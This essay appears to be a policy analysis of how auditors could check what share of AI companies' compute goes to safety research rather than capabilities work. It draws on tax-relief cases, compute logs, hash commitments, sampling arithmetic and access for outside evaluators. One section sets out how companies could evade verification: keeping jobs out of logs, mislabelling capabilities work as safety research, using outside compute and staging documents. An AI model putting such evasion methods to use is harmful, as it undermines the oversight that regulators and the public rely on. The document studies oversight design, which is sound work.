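| UK R&D relief | Science or technology, but not social science | To make an advance by resolving an uncertainty | No |
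| Rio markers | Not tested separately | To address climate change | No |
| Frascati Manual | Field of research | Socio-economic objective | No |

These systems therefore offer no working model for a regulator who wants to apply the differential-impact criterion. That doesn't prove a test of effects would fail. Governments may have avoided one because they want to support risky research, and a company paid only for successful projects would take fewer risks.

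The tax cases support asking for dated records of both the aim and the work. At Little Sandy, everyone accepted the purpose, but the company couldn't connect it to what employees had done. At Siemer, an earlier document helped expose a weak claim. These cases don't show that auditors would catch a company that wrote a convincing but false plan at the start and then kept careful records. An AI company can keep records of the work more easily than a shipyard, because its computing jobs can produce detailed logs automatically.

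The British audits and the aid studies also suggest that people who gain from a label apply it too generously, often without fraud. Neither isolates the effect of the incentive, because unclear rules and inexperience also caused errors. In Britain, 64% of the value of relief claimed by first-time claimants was wrong. AI companies would all be first-time claimants under a new compute rule, though they would have more staff and better advice than a typical small business.

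HMRC's treatment of large companies may therefore be a better guide. HMRC assigns a compliance manager to each of roughly 2,000 large businesses, reviews all their R&D claims and encourages them to disclose doubtful cases before filing. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so a regulator could watch each one at least as closely.

A commercial motive doesn't disqualify research from tax relief. The US research credit even requires the company to intend to use the results in its business, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that a company can build a vessel both to fulfil a contract and to innovate. A tax auditor can therefore ignore the question that causes most of the difficulty in classifying AI safety research, which is whether the same work also makes a model more capable.

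Tax auditors can also compare a claim with what was already known. For example, an experienced miller can tell them whether there was any real doubt about the speed of a machine. AI researchers could tell an auditor whether an experiment addressed an open question, but they disagree about which questions matter for safety. Two honest experts could therefore give opposite answers about whether the work was relevant to safety.

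Delay is also much more serious for a compute limit. HMRC's checks took an average of 246 days in 2023–24, and the Seventh Circuit decided Little Sandy's case almost nine years after the tax year it concerned. A tax authority can wait because it can recover the money later, with interest. If a company trains a stronger model under a false safety label, a fine nine years later won't undo the training run. A regulator would have to check the largest jobs before or during the run, when most of the evidence would be plans.

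## Records an auditor could inspect at an AI company

To check a safety label, an auditor would need an AI company's internal records of individual computing jobs, because its financial accounts aren't detailed enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That category would include both alignment experiments and training the next model. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

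### The computing log

Little Sandy lost its tax case because it couldn't connect an accepted purpose to hours of work. Dean and Larsen propose a database that would make this connection for computing jobs. Each workload gets an entry with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. What else the company records depends on the type of workload:

- R&D jobs: the owner, the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents the job started, and the agent that started it
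- serving customers: the account, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the exchange feeds into training
- the company's own use of its models: the same details, plus any AI R&D jobs the model launched
- monitoring: the owner, the model, the amount of text, and the workloads it monitors

Companies would also keep transcripts of model use, except where they have agreed not to retain the data.

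Chips differ in speed, so the company next converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose safety jobs use 10,000 hours on old chips, while capabilities jobs use 90,000 hours on new ones that do 2.5 times as much work per hour. Safety research gets 10% of the raw hours but only 4.3% of the computing. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so readers can spot this difference.

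AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

No common standard for such records exists yet. CSET, the Georgetown centre whose analysts labelled papers for ETO, contrasts this with financial bookkeeping, where shared principles let outsiders compare companies' accounts. Compute has no equivalent, which makes its use hard to audit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for a standard that would limit gaming without discouraging responsible risk management. Those two aims can conflict, because exempting safety tests to avoid discouraging them gives companies a reason to label more of their work as safety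 testing.

Even an accurate scheduler log shows only which chips were assigned to a job, not whether they were busy. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page, which reports on a computing cluster, notes that its figures are for hours the scheduler allocated. A company required to use a quarter of its compute for safety could therefore assign the chips to safety jobs and leave many of them idle. To detect this, an auditor needs readings from the chips as well as the scheduler's records.

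An auditor may not be able to tell from file names whether a job was safety research. One sample entry in Dean and Larsen's diagram is an R&D job that used a script called evals.py and a dataset called rl-envs-v2. The script's name suggests an evaluation, while the dataset's name suggests reinforcement learning environments. The job could have been a safety test or a step in training a stronger agent, and an auditor would have to open the files to find out.

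### Evidence of subject

A project description is the easiest record to get, but also the easiest to write for show. It is evidence only of how someone chose to describe the work. The company may have to remove the names of unreleased models before showing it to an outsider, but the description usually makes sense without them.

Code and datasets are better evidence because they determine what a computing job does. If a project claims to study deception, the auditor can check whether its data relates to deception and whether its scoring program measures it. To make other work look like safety research in these records, a company would have to change the job itself, which uses compute and may spoil the result it wanted. It could still add an unnecessary safety measurement to a capabilities experiment, so the auditor should check how much of the job's compute each part used.

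The training code alone may not show the subject of the research, since the same program can train a model to be honest or to solve mathematics problems. The data and the reward differ, but companies guard both closely because rivals could copy them. An auditor might have to read them on the company's own machines, without taking copies.

Published papers avoid most of the confidentiality problem. They prove that some work on the subject happened, but they come out late, and a company can choose which projects to publish. An auditor can also use them to check the reported size of a project. If a paper describes experiments that would need about 500 chip-hours and the company has recorded 20,000 for the project, the company should explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as failed attempts that the paper leaves out.

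AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on research whose results and code they publish, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A company could still use this compute for capabilities research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to confirm that the company had published everything, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

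Researchers may avoid using their best models and production code in experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter. AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it if the arrangement seemed to work.

### Evidence of aim

People in large organisations have to give reasons when they ask for expensive chips. An auditor cannot inspect their motives, but can compare the records of those reasons made at the time.

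| Record | What it proves | How a company could stage it | What confidentiality may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and approval dated before the work | The reason somebody accepted for starting | Add a standard safety rationale to every proposal | Plans for unreleased models |
| Team goals | What managers asked the team to achieve | Add a safety goal that has no bearing on anyone's pay or promotion | Personnel records |
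| Budget request | What the team offered in return for compute | Give the auditor one justification and the finance department another | Costs and commercial forecasts |
| Decision the result was meant to inform | Who was waiting for the answer, and why | Name a decision that nobody was prepared to change | Release dates and security weaknesses |

A record is more convincing if its author was trying to persuade someone other than the auditor. For example, a team asking the finance department for 50,000 chip-hours has to explain why the company should want the result. If the team promised a better coding product in its request but the job is labeled safety research in the log, the auditor has reason to ask about the discrepancy. The project may have had both aims, in which case the company should have reported it as mixed.

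There is some precedent for a company writing two versions of a document. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, alongside its voluntary policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if necessary. An auditor who received only the version written for outsiders would learn much less about the company's aims. The two documents can still differ for legitimate reasons, since a legal filing has to follow the statute.

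When a company trains a frontier model to study alignment, the most useful of these records is probably the one that states which decision the results were meant to inform. Suppose the plan says the company will use the alignment experiments to decide whether to release the model. If the experiments need three months and the company has already promised the model to customers in six weeks, the results can't affect that release. The experiments may still be worthwhile, but the schedule undermines the claim that the company trained the model to run them.

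The auditor also has to know that the dates are real. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes how a company can commit to evidence in advance without revealing it. The company stores a record of what ran on its chips and gives the verifier a signed *hash*, a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. The verifier can then pick records at random and require the company to open them in a secure environment that releases only an agreed summary.

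The same method could be used to date research proposals. It wouldn't show that a proposal was sincere, and a company could file several inconsistent versions and later show whichever one suited it. Having the auditor choose at random which records to open helps, but the auditor also needs a rule that each project has only one approved plan.

An auditor could also inspect the instructions people give AI agents. When a person asks an agent to run experiments, the instructions are a dated statement of what that person wanted, and Dean and Larsen's log would link the agent to the jobs it started. The instructions may be better evidence than a proposal, because the agent needs accurate instructions to do the work. An employee who wants an agent to improve a model's programming score can't easily disguise that aim without confusing the agent. However, the instructions may contain trade secrets,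 and long chains of agents could make the original request hard to find.

### Evidence of effect

An auditor can establish quite precisely whether the company reused a project's products to train its commercial models, which is one kind of effect. Production training code usually has a list of the software and datasets it depends on. If a safety project's dataset appears there, the project contributed to the model, whatever anyone intended. The auditor can also look for the connection in the log, which records whether model use feeds into training.

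The absence of such a link is weaker evidence, because engineers can read about a method and write their own version without copying a file. An auditor could ask them where an idea came from, but they may not remember. Production code is also among a company's most valuable secrets, so the company will resist opening it more than almost anything else.

An auditor can run before-and-after tests on methods as well as files if the company has kept the version of the model from before it applied the method. The comparison shows how the method changed that model's results on those tests. Because a company could pick capability tests that miss an improvement, the auditor should choose at least some of the tests and keep them private until the comparison. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle than with code, because the auditor can query a model without seeing how the company built it.

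A company's later use of a project's method is the best evidence that the project advanced capability, but that evidence arrives after the compute has been used. A regulator could therefore make the exemption provisional. If a company exempted a 5,000-hour project and used its method to train a product a year later, the regulator could deduct 5,000 hours from that year's capabilities allowance. This wouldn't undo the advance, and 5,000 hours might be far too small a deduction for a valuable method. But it would at least remove the advantage of moving work between budgets, and it would also work for the hacking tasks that start as a test and become training material.

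AI Futures Project describes another approach, in which auditors confirm that the compute went to safety research and then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The regulator would adjust the required safety share according to that gain. In its modelling, AI Futures Project assumes that a 25% safety share advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research. With only 5% left for declared capabilities work, half of the effective capabilities effort would then come from safety research, so the auditor's estimate would matter a great deal.

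All these records concern how much a project adds to capability. An auditor can also confirm that engineers installed a safeguard or that a monitor caught real misbehaviour, but neither fact provides an estimate of the harm prevented. The differential-impact criterion requires both the gain in capability and the reduction in risk, so even an auditor with complete access would have to rely on judgement for the reduction in risk.

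### What happens when companies have a reason to cheat

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities research would put everyone involved under strong pressure to evade it. Their diagram marks seven kinds of attack. Five occur between the chips and the database, where a company might keep work out of the log or record it wrongly. The other two, using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, occur between the database and the published totals.

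Dean and Larsen are concerned that executives may lie and that staff may conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They recommend that companies state explicitly in their reports that they have not used outside compute or false classifications to escape the limit. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement may want to be very sure it is true, which could lead companies to check themselves more carefully.

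Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, companies and auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This is a forecast for a system they are proposing, and it depends on those measures working against people who have studied them. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

The size of the error also depends on what the 6% is a share of. Suppose a company reports that 20% of its compute goes to capabilities. If the error is 6% of that figure, the true share could be about 21%. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true share could be 26%, and on Gan's square-root assumption, capability research would be 14% faster than the limit allowed. The second kind of error would matter more under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen discuss, where an extra six percentage points would make research about 18%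 faster. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year.

Lifland divides verification into two tasks. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. Technical methods are more promising for the second task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes evidence that would let a verifier check whether a cluster had run any undeclared workloads. The paper explicitly leaves aside which workloads a regulator should allow and whether the declared ones comply. Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up the development of verification technology so that parties who distrust one another could make agreements. The technology would be valuable for that purpose, but even with a perfect list of jobs, someone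 would still have to label which ones were safety research.

An auditor also needs correct labels to calculate an error rate for the company's labels. If experts permanently disagree about how to label an interpretability project, the auditor can report the disagreement but can't calculate how wrong the company was.

### A worked example of sampling

A hypothetical company uses 100,000 chip-hours and labels 6,000 of them as safety research. The auditor can't investigate every job, so she picks 200 of the labelled chip-hours at random and examines the job each belongs to. Each pick is ten times as likely to land on a job that used 600 chip-hours as on one that used 60, which is appropriate because the larger job contributes ten times as much to the company's total.

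In 30 of the 200 cases (15%), the job doesn't meet the agreed definition of safety research. The auditor therefore estimates that 85% of the labelled hours were safety research, which lowers the company's share from 6% to 5.1%. The 85% estimate would vary slightly from one random sample to another. Its standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% range for the valid share of labelled hours is roughly 80% to 90%. Multiplying by 6% gives a safety share between about 4.8% and 5.4%.

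If the auditor stopped there, she could only lower the company's figure. Some of the other 94,000 hours may be safety work that nobody labelled, perhaps because an engineer on a product team did it. If 2% of those 94,000 hours were safety research, that would add 1,880 hours and bring the true share to about 7%, higher than the company claimed. The auditor therefore has to sample both groups.

The unlabelled group is much harder to measure, because each percentage point represents 940 hours, compared with 60 in the labelled group. If the auditor also examines 200 units there and finds four that were safety research, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if we treat the 5.1% as exact, the company's total safety share could then be between 5.6% and 9.8%. To measure the unlabelled group as precisely as the labelled one, in hours, the auditor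 would need a sample of about 7,400. She could save a lot of effort by sampling heavily from teams that sometimes do safety work and lightly from the rest, then weighting the results.

How much of this is necessary depends on what the figure is for. Under a limit on capabilities compute, the company has an incentive to point out safety work that it forgot to exempt, so the auditor can concentrate on the hours it did exempt. If the figure is meant to measure how much safety research the company does, the hours it did not exempt matter too.

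Sampling can also give an unreliable result if one job accounts for a large share of the hours. If a single training run used 3,000 of the 6,000 labelled hours, about half of the sampled hours will come from it, and the result will depend mostly on how the auditor classifies that run. The auditor should examine the largest jobs individually and sample the rest.

The same arithmetic applies to the random project descriptions that Dean and Larsen want companies to publish. The chance that 30 draws include no mislabelled work is about 4% if 10% of the exempt compute is mislabelled, and 55% if 2% is. If companies published a fresh sample every two weeks, a persistent false label would very likely come up within a year.

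### When two auditors disagree

The example assumes that the auditor's verdicts are right. To find out how much depends on the auditor, a colleague could judge the same 200 cases independently. Their results might look like this:

| | Second auditor accepts the label | Second auditor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor accepts the label | 160 | 10 |
| First auditor rejects it | 10 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. Each accepts 85% of the labels, so they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, if they chose independently at random. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, which is fairly good but well short of perfect.

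The two auditors each reject 30 labels and report the same safety share, 5.1%, but they agree on only 20 of the rejections. Removing only the labels that both reject gives a share of 5.4%, and removing every label that either rejects gives 4.8%. In this example, disagreement about the definition matters about as much as chance variation in the sample. A larger sample would reduce the chance variation but not the disagreement.

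Auditors can learn more by answering separate questions about each job. They might record its subject, why the company approved it and whether production training used the results, then compare their answers to each question. If they agree about subjects but disagree about likely effects, a longer list of topics won't resolve the disagreement. They should also judge jobs from both groups in a mixed order, without seeing the company's labels, which could influence them.

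Experts who disagree about where the danger lies could test Westover and Sheffield's definition in a trial like this before any law relied on it.

### Who could get access

Anthropic has announced the arrangement closest to an audit of safety labels. It plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They will monitor measurements like those in its September post, which include how the company allocates compute. This could mean checking each label or only confirming that Anthropic added up its own labels correctly. The evaluators may also not get to see budget requests or team goals, which are some of the best evidence of aim, because a risk assessment team may not need them.

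In December 2026, thezvi wrote that AI companies were giving evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Production training code would probably be among the last things they opened. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes outside evaluators as short of resources and often unable to see much of how developers build their models. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed ways to audit a model without the developer handing it over. Such methods would help with before-and-after tests, but an auditor trying to learn why a company ran a job also needs documents and conversations.

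OpenAI made a similar commitment. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. thezvi later noted that OpenAI had announced it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI had also recently fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation.

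Whoever is right, the episode matters for audits of aim because documents are fairly easy to stage, and the people who know whether a safety rationale was genuine are those who attended the meetings. AI Futures Project suggests that harsh penalties for cheating, interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how much compute serves outside customers. Employees would be at least as useful for checking safety labels, but only if they can talk to an auditor without risking their jobs.

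Who would pay the auditors is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked the same question about the evaluators and told CNBC that they need a viable business model. If the company pays, an auditor who rejects too many labels may not get another contract. HMRC doesn't have this problem because taxpayers fund it.

Governments have so far given auditors little specific power over what companies label as safety research. The voluntary accord that President Trump presented to AI companies in September 2026 encourages them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A company could meet this provision by hiring an evaluator to test its models, without showing the evaluator any computing logs.

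State law is more binding but mostly covers other matters. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the approach of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would extend nationwide. That approach covers public safety frameworks and reports on models, the risks of internal use, and incidents, with rules on what companies may redact, but not how companies classify their research. An audit under another state law, such as Illinois's SB 315, would check those classifications only if the law, or a document it requires the company to follow, included them in the audit.

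Dean and Larsen propose that companies first put their compute disclosures in their frameworks under the existing law, SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Liability would deter a company from publishing a number it knew to be false, but it would be much less effective against a company that chose a broad definition of safety research, stated it openly and applied it to every compute job.
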